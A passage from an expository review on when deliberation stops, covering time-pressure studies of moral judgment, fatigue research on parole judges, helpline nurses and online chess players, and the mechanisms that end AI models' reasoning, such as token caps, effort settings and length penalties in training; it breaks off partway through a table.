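In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts part of the criticism, granting that neither kind of answer is reliably faster. He still thinks they come from different processes, one more emotional and the other more rational. His main evidence is from patients with brain damage. For example, those with damage to a frontal brain area involved in emotion are far more likely to make outcome-based judgments. If he is right, a deadline would not favour either process.

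A Japanese experiment found that people did change their minds, but in the opposite direction from the original prediction. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, read a version of the switch dilemma aloud to 119 female students and gave them five seconds to say whether they should pull the lever. The students then filled in a short questionnaire, answered again with no time limit, and answered a third time after discussing the dilemma for about five minutes in groups of three or four. The share in favour of pulling the lever fell from 52.9 per cent under time pressure to 43.7 per cent after deliberation and 37.0 per cent after discussion.

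Every student went through the stages in the same order, and no comparison group answered three times without the extra thought. In the questionnaire, students said how far they agreed with claims such as that pulling the lever violates someone's basic human rights, so some may have met an argument they had not considered. The discussion exposed them to their classmates' opinions. The fall could therefore come from new arguments or social pressure as well as from longer thought.

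### Refusing to act

Hashimoto and colleagues used the questionnaire to find out why students chose not to pull the lever. Those who said they did not want to be responsible for harming one person were consistently less likely to pull it. Agreement with statements about dignity and rights did not consistently predict students' answers. Many of the judgments that psychologists would label rule-based may therefore have come from reluctance to take responsibility, and that reluctance was stronger after the discussion.

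In the usual dilemmas, the outcome-based answer is always to act and the rule-based answer is always to do nothing, so someone who dislikes acting under pressure will seem to be following a rule. The lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* describe how Gawronski and colleagues separated these motives in 2017 and found that cognitive load made people more inclined to do nothing, but no less sensitive to consequences.

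This explains some of the early load results without the dual-process model, but it does not fit all the evidence. According to the lecture notes, a general pull towards inaction should have reduced the number of outcome-based first answers in Bago and De Neys's studies, where participants were also under load. And in the Japanese experiment, students became less willing to act when they had more time.

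Deliberation can also make people pay more attention to rules. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, while their sensitivity to consequences and their preference for acting or not acting stayed the same. This makes sense if people can reason about moral rules, as the radiologist does when she asks what a daughter owes her father.

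Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, give another reason to doubt that people simply switch between intuition and deliberation. They asked people how they had reached particular moral decisions and found that reliance on intuition and reliance on deliberation varied independently, as did reliance on rules and reliance on weighing costs against benefits. A person can use both her gut feeling and a careful list of pros and cons in the same decision, and a time limit might reduce her reliance on either or both.

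### Equal shares and larger totals

Outside sacrificial dilemmas, time pressure sometimes has clearer effects. Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, studied choices between an equal division of money and an unequal one that sometimes had a larger total. They assigned 751 people to decide within seven seconds and 750 to wait at least that long. Each person made six choices, and one choice per pair of participants counted for real money.

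In one choice, participants could take 10 for themselves and give a stranger either 10 or 18. Under time pressure, 64 per cent chose the equal split, against 56 per cent of those who had to wait, although the unequal option would have left them no worse off. When the unequal option was 11 for themselves and 19 for the stranger, the figures were 62 and 52 per cent, even though the equal split left participants slightly worse off. Over all six choices, the share of people whose pattern of choices favoured the largest total was 8 to 12 percentage points lower under time pressure, depending on how Persson and Tinghög classified the patterns.

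This fits the idea that more thought favours outcome-based choices. Random answers would have brought the figures closer to an even split, but hurried people moved further from it, so carelessness is not a good explanation. However, seeing that one option has a larger total takes some arithmetic. The people who waited may have cared no more about the total than the others and only had longer to work it out. In that case, the delay helped them see which option served their values, not decide what to value. Exploratory analysis suggested that women accounted for most of the effect.

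The same participants then judged transactions that many people find repugnant, such as a legal market in kidneys. Persson and Tinghög expected hurried people to be more opposed, but found no significant difference. Both groups accepted the efficient but repugnant option about a third of the time. In the kidney case, 32 per cent of the hurried group and 29 per cent of the delayed group would have allowed the market.

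### Punishing unfairness

In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) looked at whether people would pay to punish someone who had taken advantage of them. Participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the first experiment, both players gained 10 cents if both cooperated, and neither gained anything if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 cents and the other player lost 10. Participants could then spend up to 5 cents to take ten times as much from their partner. They played 20 rounds, each with a different partner, and did not know that a computer program made the partners' choices.

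Philippsen and colleagues used a statistical model to separate moral punishment, in which a cooperator punishes a defector for defecting, from a general tendency to punish anybody. They ran three experiments:

- With 206 participants, a five-second limit reduced moral punishment. It also made people more likely to punish indiscriminately, and made defectors more likely to punish partners who had cooperated.
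- With 508 participants, an enforced 30-second pause for thought increased moral punishment. It also made defectors more likely to punish other defectors.
- With 527 participants, everyone had the 30-second pause, but one group had to think about whether punishment would pay and the other about whether the partner had been fair. Moral punishment was lower in the group that thought about its own interest.

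The first two results suggest that people need some thought to aim their punishment at those who broke a norm. The third is more useful for studying stopping rules. Both groups paused for the same length of time, but what they thought about still made a difference, so nobody could predict the effect of another half-minute from its length alone. The same may be true of the radiologist's last evening before the deadline, which she could spend thinking about her pension or about her father's loneliness.

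### Helping friends and strangers

*The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* (Zhang and Huang, 2026) reports the largest effects of time pressure in any of these experiments. Zhang and Huang gave 150 Chinese students 30 short scenarios in which somebody needed help while the student was busy with an important task. Students chose to help in 34 per cent of cases when they had unlimited time, 62 per cent when they had 3.0 seconds, and 69 per cent when they had 1.9 seconds.

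In a second experiment, with 120 students, Zhang and Huang put the names of real people into the scenarios:

| Person in need | Helped with no limit | Helped within 3.0 seconds | Helped within 1.9 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Acquaintance | 62% | 68% | 75% |
| Stranger | 19% | 28% | 35% |

Time pressure increased helping in every row, but who needed help mattered far more than how long the student had. Time pressure had the smallest effect on helping friends, perhaps because students nearly always helped them anyway.

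These figures need some caution. The choices were hypothetical, so a student who chose to help gave up nothing. The time limit applied only to the decision screen. Students could read each scenario for as long as they liked beforehand, so they may have decided before the clock started. The paper also reports an effect size of 0.342 for the first experiment, but the accompanying test result implies about 0.70.

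Tinghög and colleagues found no similar effect when real money was at stake. Their participants could keep a small sum or give it to a charity, and they gave it away in 44.1 per cent of choices made within seven seconds and 46.3 per cent of those made after a delay. The tasks differ in several ways, so this result doesn't refute Zhang and Huang, but it makes it hard to believe that hurried people are kinder as a general rule.

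### Honesty

Philippsen and colleagues note that findings also differ on whether intuition or deliberation leads people to tell the truth when they could profit from a lie. They test two accounts of moral behaviour on punishment, and these accounts would make opposite predictions about lying. If people's first impulse is selfish and they need time to overcome it, a deadline should produce more lies. If moral norms guide the first impulse and people only later consider what they stand to lose, a deadline should produce more honesty.

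Each account could be right in some situations. For example, hurried people might lie readily when there is no identifiable victim, but hold back when they can see whom they would hurt. As long as the findings conflict, they do not support a general rule that deadlines make people either more or less honest.

### Seconds and weeks

All of these experiments vary thinking time very little. In Philippsen and colleagues' first experiment, the group without a deadline was told to take its time and deliberate carefully. Its median punishment decision still took only 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for the group with a deadline. The two groups differed in moral punishment, but their median decision times differed by only about a second.

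Longer delays have a different weakness. An experimenter can stop a participant from answering for 35 seconds but cannot make her think for that long. She may decide after ten seconds and then wait. Even if she thinks the whole time, she has only the facts and arguments she brought with her, whereas the radiologist could use a month to read, talk to her brother and spend weekends with her father. In the formal theory, the value of another step of thought depends on what it might reveal, and half a minute alone at a computer is unlikely to reveal much. Hashimoto and colleagues' discussion groups came closest to supplying something new, but they lasted only five minutes.

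In these studies, the experimenter usually sets both the deadline and the delay, so participants don't decide for themselves when they have thought enough. The results therefore provide evidence about what happens when someone else ends deliberation, but little about how well people judge when to end it. Outside the laboratory, tiredness often affects that judgment.

### Slow responders

Time limits can also create a difference between groups even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80 out of 100 people answer quickly, and 40 of them make outcome-based judgments. The other 20 answer slowly, and 15 of them make outcome-based judgments. If everyone has enough time, 55 per cent of the judgments are outcome-based. If the slow people miss the deadline and the researchers exclude them, the figure is 50 per cent. Deliberation would appear to have raised it by five percentage points, although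 each person would have given the same answer with or without the deadline.

Judging by the published counts, about 20 of the 543 people in Tinghög and colleagues' time-pressure group are missing from each dilemma, presumably because they ran out of time. If all of them would have rejected the sacrifice, the gap between the groups on the switch dilemma would shrink from about seven points to five and would no longer be significant. The gap on the footbridge dilemma would barely change.

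Researchers have ways to limit the loss of slow participants from the sample. Persson and Tinghög reminded late participants of the time limit but still accepted their answers, and the results were similar with and without those people. Philippsen and colleagues made anyone who missed the deadline repeat the decision, which kept slow people in the sample but gave them a second look at the choice.

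### Whether the slower answer is better

De Neys warns against assuming that more thought always improves a moral judgment. He traces the common belief that a considered answer is always better than a hurried one to research on puzzles such as the bat and the ball, where the tempting answer is wrong and careful thought often corrects it. This belief does not always hold for arithmetic either. In one study he describes, people had to say whether sums such as (32 − 8) / 4 leave a remainder. Some did the full calculation, while others relied on the fact that all the numbers were even, a shortcut that often gives the right answer. On problems where the shortcut worked, people with less mental capacity did better than those with more, who tended to do the full calculation and sometimes made mistakes.

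In that study, the researchers could check who was right. Sacrificial dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a shift towards outcome-based judgments is an improvement only if those judgments are better, which is the point in dispute. After deliberating, 11 fewer of the Japanese students were willing to pull the lever. They may have seen a good reason not to pull it, or they may have lost their nerve, and the counts don't show which.

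## Field data: fatigue and time allocation among judges, nurses and chess players

The radiologist does most of her thinking about her father in the evening, after a full day of reading scans. The day's work may make her stop too soon, depending partly on what tiredness is. One explanation is that hard thinking uses up something she needs to keep doing it. The other is that she is as able as she was in the morning, but each bit of effort feels harder because her mind could be doing something else.

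Researchers have looked for the effects of tiredness in judges, nurses and online chess players, who make real decisions one after another and leave a record of when they made each one.

### Two explanations of tiredness

The theory of ego depletion, which dates from 1998, treats self-control as a limited resource, so someone who has just used it on one task should do worse on the next task that needs it. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues tested this prediction with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories (*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, 2021). In some laboratories, participants crossed out the letter "e" in a printed text, and one group had instructions that demanded more self-control. The researchers then measured how long participants persisted with unsolvable puzzles. In the other laboratories, participants wrote a story, with or without difficult restrictions,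 and then answered questions that needed careful estimation.

The ego-depletion effect was 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant. If it were real, a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 51.7 per cent of the time, instead of 50. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of around 0.30. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, an earlier test in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people, had found an effect of 0.04.

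The theory's defenders can argue that a single laboratory task is not much like a day's work. This is a better defence than pointing out that Vohs and colleagues left out 30 per cent of their participants, which they did under rules set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was significant and seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue, but it was still tiny, at 0.08.

The second explanation is based on opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) describe an emerging view that the unpleasant feeling of mental effort reflects this cost. After hours of hard thinking the cost rises, and people become less willing to go on. If this is right, the radiologist would need a better reason to think hard at eleven at night than at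 nine in the morning, but she could still think clearly if the hospital rang to say that her father had fallen.

On this account, fatigue feeds into a stopping rule by lowering the net value of further computation, so a tired person should stop earlier even if more thought would improve her choice as much as ever. Stopping earlier can be sensible if the fatigue reflects a real harm, such as lost sleep, but it is less sensible if she feels just as tired when considering a question about her father as one about her car insurance.

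### Leaning on defaults

Andersson and colleagues use an economic theory called rational inattention to work out what a tired person will do when she stops early. The theory describes someone who has beliefs about which situations are common, and who decides how much information to gather when information has a price. Her probability of choosing option a when the facts are s is

P(a | s) = P(a)e<sup>U(a,s)/λ</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> P(b)e<sup>U(b,s)/λ</sup>

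P(a) is how often she chooses option a overall, U(a,s) is the value of option a if the facts are s, and λ is the value she gives up for each unit of information. The sum covers all her options. When λ is low, the facts largely determine her choice, but as λ rises, her choice depends more on what she usually does.

Suppose a nurse on a telephone helpline knows that 80 per cent of callers with a certain complaint can wait and 20 per cent need urgent care. A correct answer is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. Becoming certain about a caller takes half a unit of information, but she can also settle for less. Her best policy at different costs is:

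| Cost of a unit of information | Callers she tells to wait | Urgent callers she recognizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 83% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 89% | 47% |
| 0.67 | 97% | 11% |
| Above 0.72 | 100% | 0% |

When the cost rises from 0.33 to 0.67, she goes from recognizing most of the urgent callers to missing nearly all of them. Slightly above 0.67, she stops asking questions and gives every caller the same answer.

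The example treats both mistakes as equally bad. If missing an urgent caller were much worse than alarming a healthy one, her fallback would be to send everyone to a doctor. Tired people may become more cautious instead of more careless, so a researcher has to know which answer is the fallback before looking for signs of fatigue.

### The parole boards

A parole judge's default is to refuse, since a refusal leaves the prisoner where he is. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges on 50 days. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker, and decided between 14 and 35 cases a day at about six minutes each. A late-morning snack and a lunch break divided the day into three sessions.

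At the start of a session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 per cent of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 per cent after the break. The pattern remained when Danziger and colleagues controlled for the severity of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. All eight judges ruled favourably more often early in a session than late.

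Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges and led them to choose the easier option. Refusals did seem easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts were about half as long. Almost half of the refusals also allowed a review, typically about a month later, so the judges were often postponing a decision.

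If tiredness had this effect, the board members had not noticed it. Danziger and colleagues showed 16 of them three descriptions of how a case's place in the session might affect the ruling. None chose the one that matched the data, and 15 thought the order made no difference. A judge who doesn't know that she refuses more requests as the morning goes on cannot decide whether the time she saves justifies the extra refusals.

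Danziger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure fatigue or mood, and that they could not separate the effect of food from that of rest because the judges ate during every break. The fall to nearly zero depends on the last few cases in unusually long sessions. When the researchers looked at only the first 80 per cent of cases in each session, the drop was around 45 percentage points instead of 65.

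### Two replies to the parole study

Danziger and colleagues had argued that the order of cases was close to random, because it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order was not close to random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend was still there after they allowed for legal representation. However, *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) points out that they did not report whether the trend had become smaller.

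Glöckner thought the effect was suspiciously large. A fall from 65 to 5 per cent is about 1.96 standard deviations, more than thirty times the effect that Vohs and colleagues later found in the laboratory. He accepted that a morning of hearings might be more exhausting than a laboratory task, but showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the same pattern.

He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36 per cent deserved a favourable ruling. The imaginary judge always decides correctly. Favourable rulings take her 7.37 minutes on average and refusals 5.21, as in the real data, and a session lasts at most an hour. If the next case would take her over the hour, she takes her break first and starts the next session with that case.

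If a judge has five minutes left before a break, only 12 per cent of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones. About 13 per cent of the cases she could still finish are favourable, against 36 per cent of all cases, so the rulings just before a break are mostly refusals. The cases she postpones are disproportionately favourable, and they raise the rate of favourable rulings at the start of the next session.

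This explanation has gaps too. It requires the judge to guess how long a case will take before she begins it, perhaps from the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer, but Danziger and colleagues say that the judges received no details in advance. When Glöckner removed this foresight from his simulation, the drop shrank to about 15 points. The remaining drop came from how Danziger and colleagues had trimmed the last 5 per cent of each session, combined with a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow one another. The simulated rate also started at about 45 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the real judges, and the simulation does not easily explain why they were so favourable early in the morning. Glöckner estimates that time management accounts for a drop of 15 to 45 points. He could not test this on the real rulings because the data providers did not let Danziger and colleagues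 share them.

The parole data are therefore weak evidence about how much tiredness affects judgment, though they do not rule out an effect. Glöckner's judge uses a reasonable stopping rule to decide when to stop hearing cases, but she thinks about each case for as long as it needs.

### Swedish nurses on the telephone

Andersson and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by studying specialist nurses at 1177 direct, a Swedish medical advice phone line. A nurse takes about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours. After each call, she rates how urgently the patient needs to see someone, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". The system assigns incoming calls to nurses in an essentially random order, so tired and fresh nurses get similar patients at the same time of day.

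The researchers first explored 203,100 judgments to find fair ways of comparing tired nurses with rested ones. They then fixed their hypotheses and analyses, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. They made two comparisons:

- On weekday afternoons, the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had been there for about 36 minutes and had taken four. This sample had 9,648 calls.
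- Some nurses took at least five calls in quick succession, had a break of 8 to 40 minutes, and then took at least five more. The researchers compared the calls before the break with those after it, in a sample of 4,940 calls.

They tested two hypotheses in each sample. One was that tired nurses would more often give their personal default, the rating that the same nurse most often gave for that type of complaint. The other was that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, since sending a patient to a doctor is safer than asking more questions and getting the answer wrong.

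| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of fatigue (95 per cent interval) | Times likelier under no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning against afternoon shift | Personal default | Odds multiplied by 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Morning against afternoon shift | Urgency | 0.05 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before against after a break | Personal default | Odds multiplied by 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
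| Before against after a break | Urgency | −0.04 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

The last column gives Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. All four favour no effect by more than 22 to 1, and Andersson and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence for decision fatigue, the idea that a long run of decisions makes later ones worse. In the break comparison, both estimates are in the opposite direction to the one decision fatigue predicts.

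However, the Bayes factors overstate the case against fatigue, because they depend on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis predicts. The urgency scale spans four points, but the starting assumptions gave a probability of more than two thirds to effects larger than that. No data could fit such predictions well, so the Bayes factors strongly favour no effect. A rough recalculation, using effects of the size the study was designed to detect, still favours no effect by more than ten to one in the break comparison, but the odds are much closer to even in the shift comparison. For urgency, a conventional one-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.03 in favour of fatigue.

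The size of the estimates is better evidence. Andersson and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, or odds multiplied by 1.5. None of the four intervals includes an effect that large. The morning nurses may have rated callers as slightly more urgent, by an estimated 0.07 of a point on the scale. A nearly complete shift of hard, repetitive work therefore made little difference to these judgments.

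The study did not measure how tired anyone felt, and the researchers had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, so they may have counted some paperwork as rest. The nurses also used software that guided them through a patient's symptoms. A tired nurse who is given a list of questions may be less likely to skip one than the radiologist, who has to think of her own.

### Why a review found more fatigue

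*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. Here, however, 45 per cent of the statistical tests of decision fatigue found a significant effect, in decisions about diagnosis, medical tests, prescriptions and treatment. If fatigue made no difference and researchers reported every statistical test, only about 5 per cent should have been significant.

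The excess could reflect real effects, but it could also come from the way many researchers measure fatigue, which is to compare decisions made early and late in the day. In the Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of callers at around eight in the morning, 19.3 per cent at around six in the evening and 21.1 per cent at around midnight. Anyone measuring tiredness by time of day would have reported an effect. But people who ring at midnight probably have different complaints from morning callers, and their local clinics are closed. When Andersson and colleagues compared tired and fresh nurses at the same hour, most of the difference disappeared.

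Researchers can also choose among many signs of fatigue after seeing the data. Tired nurses might spend longer on calls because they need more time to take in each answer, or less time because they ask fewer questions. In the Swedish study, calls were slightly longer just before a break than just after it, but slightly shorter among the morning nurses than among the afternoon ones. A researcher looking for fatigue could have interpreted either result as evidence of it. Andersson and colleagues avoided this by classifying call length as exploratory in advance. Maier and colleagues also complain that researchers define decision fatigue inconsistently and measure it inadequately.

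Counting significant results doesn't measure the size of the effects, and the settings also differ. Persson, one of the Swedish team, had earlier found that an orthopaedic clinic scheduled surgery for about 40 per cent of patients seen at the start of a half-day shift and 20 per cent of those seen at the end. Deciding whether to operate may leave more room for a doctor's inclinations than rating a caller's symptoms with software.

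Another study of helpline nurses did find an effect, so the setting cannot be the whole explanation. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, Allan and colleagues (2019) report that the odds of a conservative decision, such as arranging for the caller to see someone the same day, rose by 5.5 per cent with each call since the nurse's last break. The total number of calls or hours in the shift made no significant difference. The Swedish break comparison should have picked up a similar rise, but its urgency ratings were, if anything, lower before the break. It will be hard to tell whether the nurses or the methods explain the different results until researchers run the same preregistered analysis on both services.

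### How chess players spend their time

Studies of fatigue examine whether the effort of thinking affects decisions. To judge whether people stop thinking at sensible moments, researchers also need to know how much further thought would have improved those decisions. Chess is useful here because a computer can estimate that improvement.

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 519 million moves from 12.5 million games on the website Lichess. Each player has a clock that runs while she thinks, and she loses if it reaches zero. Time limits ranged from one minute per player to half an hour plus 20 seconds per move.

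For each position, Russek and colleagues ran the chess program Stockfish twice. A search one move deep represented a quick glance, and a search fifteen moves deep, which plays better than a grandmaster, approximated the true value of each move. The benefit of computation is the chance of winning with the deep search's move minus the chance of winning with the quick search's move, both estimated by the deep search. In one of their examples, the quick search recommends capturing a pawn with the queen, but the deep search shows that this lets the opponent force checkmate, so the benefit is large. In another, both searches recommend the same move, so the benefit is zero.

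In all eleven types of game, players took longer when thinking was worth more. When the benefit was 0.4 rather than zero, they spent about 0.67 seconds longer on a move in one-minute games and about 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games. Both are about 1.1 per cent of the starting time, so players seem to scale their thinking to the time they have. The extra thinking time levelled off as the benefit grew.

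A player can't know the benefit of thinking before she has done it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, treating the value of each promising move as uncertain. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer when they couldn't be sure beforehand that the obvious move was best, even in positions where the deep search confirmed it. The radiologist's hour with the inspection reports was worthwhile for the same reason, even though it probably wouldn't change her choice.

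Stronger players matched their thinking time to its benefit more closely than weaker players did. The difference was consistent but modest, and the link was weak even among strong players. Within a single game, the correlation between thinking time and benefit was roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes.

### Where players depart from the ideal

When a chess player spends time thinking about one move, she has less time for later moves. Russek and colleagues measured how much this reduces the chance of winning by comparing how often people won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. The reduction grew faster than the time spent, and it was larger for players who had less time remaining. Losing twenty seconds matters much more to a player with thirty seconds left than to one with two and a half minutes.

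From these figures, the researchers worked out the longest a player should be willing to think for a given benefit. The resulting policy reproduced the general shape of real thinking times, including the levelling off. Real players departed from it in two ways:

- They should have moved steadily faster as their clocks ran down. In fact, the time left affected them less than it should have, and they were slowest in the middle of the game. Part of the reason may be that people memorize openings, so they have less to think about early on than Stockfish's estimates suggest.
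- Two players with equal time left, in equally good positions and with the same benefit from thinking, should take equally long. But their thinking times also depended on the type of game. Players may learn a typical pace for each type and use it without recalculating.

The second departure looks like a habit that saves players from deciding how long to think, and it gives roughly the right answer over many games of the same type.

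The data do not show how players achieve this. Hard positions often contain several plausible moves, and people generally take longer to choose when they have more options or when the options are close in value. A player who slows down whenever she feels unsure would spend more time where thinking is worth more, without estimating the benefit of thinking or the value of the time it uses. The levelling off could have a similar cause, since response times in many tasks rise more and more slowly as the choice gets harder. Russek and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but note that it would not explain why thinking times also depend on the clock.

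### From chess and triage to moral reflection

In most of these decisions, people apply values they already have. A chess player wants to win, and a nurse wants to give each caller the right rating. Parole judges come closer to deliberating about values, since they may have to weigh a prisoner's freedom against other people's safety. But the law specifies much of what they should consider, and at six minutes a case they have little time to reconsider the purpose of parole.

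Russek and colleagues could measure the benefit of thinking only because they could use Stockfish to judge which move was better. The radiologist has no comparable way to check her decision, which also makes it hard for her to learn when to stop. Chess players find out within minutes whether they won, and some play thousands of games, which may be how stronger players learn to recognize the positions that deserve more time. The radiologist will make this decision once and will never see how the alternative would have turned out. Her sense that she has thought enough could still be accurate, but she has had little chance to test it.

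Some of the methods would transfer better to moral questions. Andersson and colleagues could check whether tired nurses fell back on their usual ratings even though the researchers didn't know which ratings were correct. Researchers could similarly find out how someone normally answers a certain kind of moral question, then check whether she gives that answer more often at the end of a long day. They would learn whether fatigue makes people rely on the values they already have, though not whether those values are right.

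They would also have to watch for the pattern Glöckner found. People may put off hard questions when they expect to run out of time. If the radiologist decides small matters at night and leaves her father's care for Saturday morning, her late decisions will be quick and conventional because they are easy, not because she is tired.

The radiologist, unlike the judges and nurses, can also return to the same question. A judge who refuses a request at noon has usually finished with it for at least a month. If the radiologist gives up at eleven at night, she can continue after some sleep. Tiredness ends her deliberation for good only if she treats what she thought at eleven as her decision, or if she owes the hospital an answer in the morning.

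## Training and engineering results: how AI reasoning is brought to a stop

Tiredness can stop a person from deliberating, but a reasoning model doesn't get tired, so something else has to end its reasoning. Software can cut off the reasoning trace at a fixed length. The user or developer can choose a setting that makes the model reason for more or less time. Training can make the model tend to end its trace at a certain point. A second program, called a controller, can also read the trace as it grows and end it. Commercial models usually combine the first three methods.

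### Hard caps

A hard cap on tokens is the easiest mechanism to build. The software counts the tokens and stops generating when the count reaches the cap, regardless of how good the reasoning is or whether the model is halfway through a sentence.

OpenAI warns in its guide for developers that a model can reach its token limit before it writes any visible answer, and that the developer still pays for the reasoning. It suggests leaving room at first for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output.

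Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of a cap on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using 1,319 grade-school maths problems:

| Cap (tokens) | Responses cut off | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 2.3% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

The model was the same in every row, so the low scores came from the cap, not from an inability to do the sums. In a separate run, Verma switched on the model's reasoning trace and set a cap of 256 tokens. On average, the reasoning used the whole allowance and left no tokens for the answer, and accuracy was 8.4 per cent.

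A gentler method stops the reasoning but still asks for an answer. When the model reaches the limit, the software adds a line to the trace saying that the thinking is over, and the model answers from what it has written so far. The radiologist would be in the same position if the hospital called on Friday and insisted on a yes or no.

Software can also prevent a model from stopping. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, set a minimum length for the trace. If a model was about to finish before reaching it, the software inserted the word "Wait" and the model carried on. They tried this on the thirty problems of a 2024 American maths competition:

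| Minimum reasoning (tokens) | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 47% | 33% |
| 6,000 | 63% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 53% |
| 20,000 | 73% | 47% |
| 24,000 | 67% | 40% |

Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so many of the changes in score could be chance. Still, the first 2,000 tokens helped each model solve seven more problems, and each solved two fewer when the minimum rose from 20,000 to 24,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B solved 24 problems instead of 20 when it used the 24,000 tokens to make three separate attempts and combine them into one answer.

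### Effort settings and requested budgets

Developers used to be able to set the maximum number of tokens that Anthropic's Claude models could use for internal reasoning, according to *Extended thinking*, a page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. Claude Fable 5.1 and several other recent models return an error if a developer tries to set this limit, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*.

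The replacement is a choice of effort level. Anthropic's current documentation, *Effort*, lists five levels, from "low" to "max", and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The level shapes the prompt that the model receives, but the model still ends its own reasoning. At a low level it still reasons about hard problems, though less than at higher levels. The default is "high" for most Claude models that offer the setting and "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5. Developers can also set a hard cap on total output and an advisory token budget for a long task.

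OpenAI has a similar system, with levels ranging from "none" to "max". Each model supports only some of them; GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, does not support "none". Within each level, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones.

Lowering the effort can do more than shorten the trace. Anthropic warns that at the lowest effort level, its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check in long tasks with detailed instructions. If the radiologist had asked it to look into local care services at that level, it might have gathered less information as well as reasoned less.

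More effort does not always help much either. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 gets most of the gain at the "high" effort level, and that "max" often adds only a little. It advises developers to run their own tests and choose a lower level where quality holds up. That works for a company with a thousand customer queries and a way to grade the replies, but it is less useful to someone with one question about her father.

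A user can also write a number into the prompt and hope that the model keeps to it. Verma tested this on grade-school maths with two Qwen models:

| Tokens requested | Tokens Qwen3-8B used | Tokens Qwen3-30B-A3B used |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

When Verma asked Qwen3-8B for 256 tokens, it exceeded that limit on 82.5 per cent of the problems. When he asked for 1,024, it averaged 28 per cent below the target. He concludes that each model moved towards a length that depended on the problem. The request still had some influence, since Qwen3-8B used 1.7 times as many tokens when asked for four times as many. But anyone who needs a firm limit would have to enforce it with software. Accuracy hardly changed, which is unsurprising because both models nearly always solved the problems.

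### How training sets the stopping point

Developers can use reinforcement learning to change how likely a model is, at a given point, to produce the marker that ends its reasoning trace. The model attempts the same problem several times, and software checks and scores each answer. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts, including the end marker, more likely in similar situations.

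One way to score an attempt is to give it 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract a charge for each token. If p(n) is the chance of a correct answer after n thousand tokens, and c is the charge per thousand, the expected score is

p(n) − c × n

Another thousand tokens are worth generating only if they raise p by more than c. This is the value-of-computation test, with value measured by correctness.

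Suppose the charge is 0.02 per 1,000 tokens. If another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.80 to 0.83, the model gains 0.03 for a charge of 0.02 and should continue. If they would raise it only to 0.81, the model should stop. With no charge, any gain at all justifies going on. Here is how the scores might look for one problem:

| Tokens | Chance of a correct answer | Expected score with the charge |
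|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
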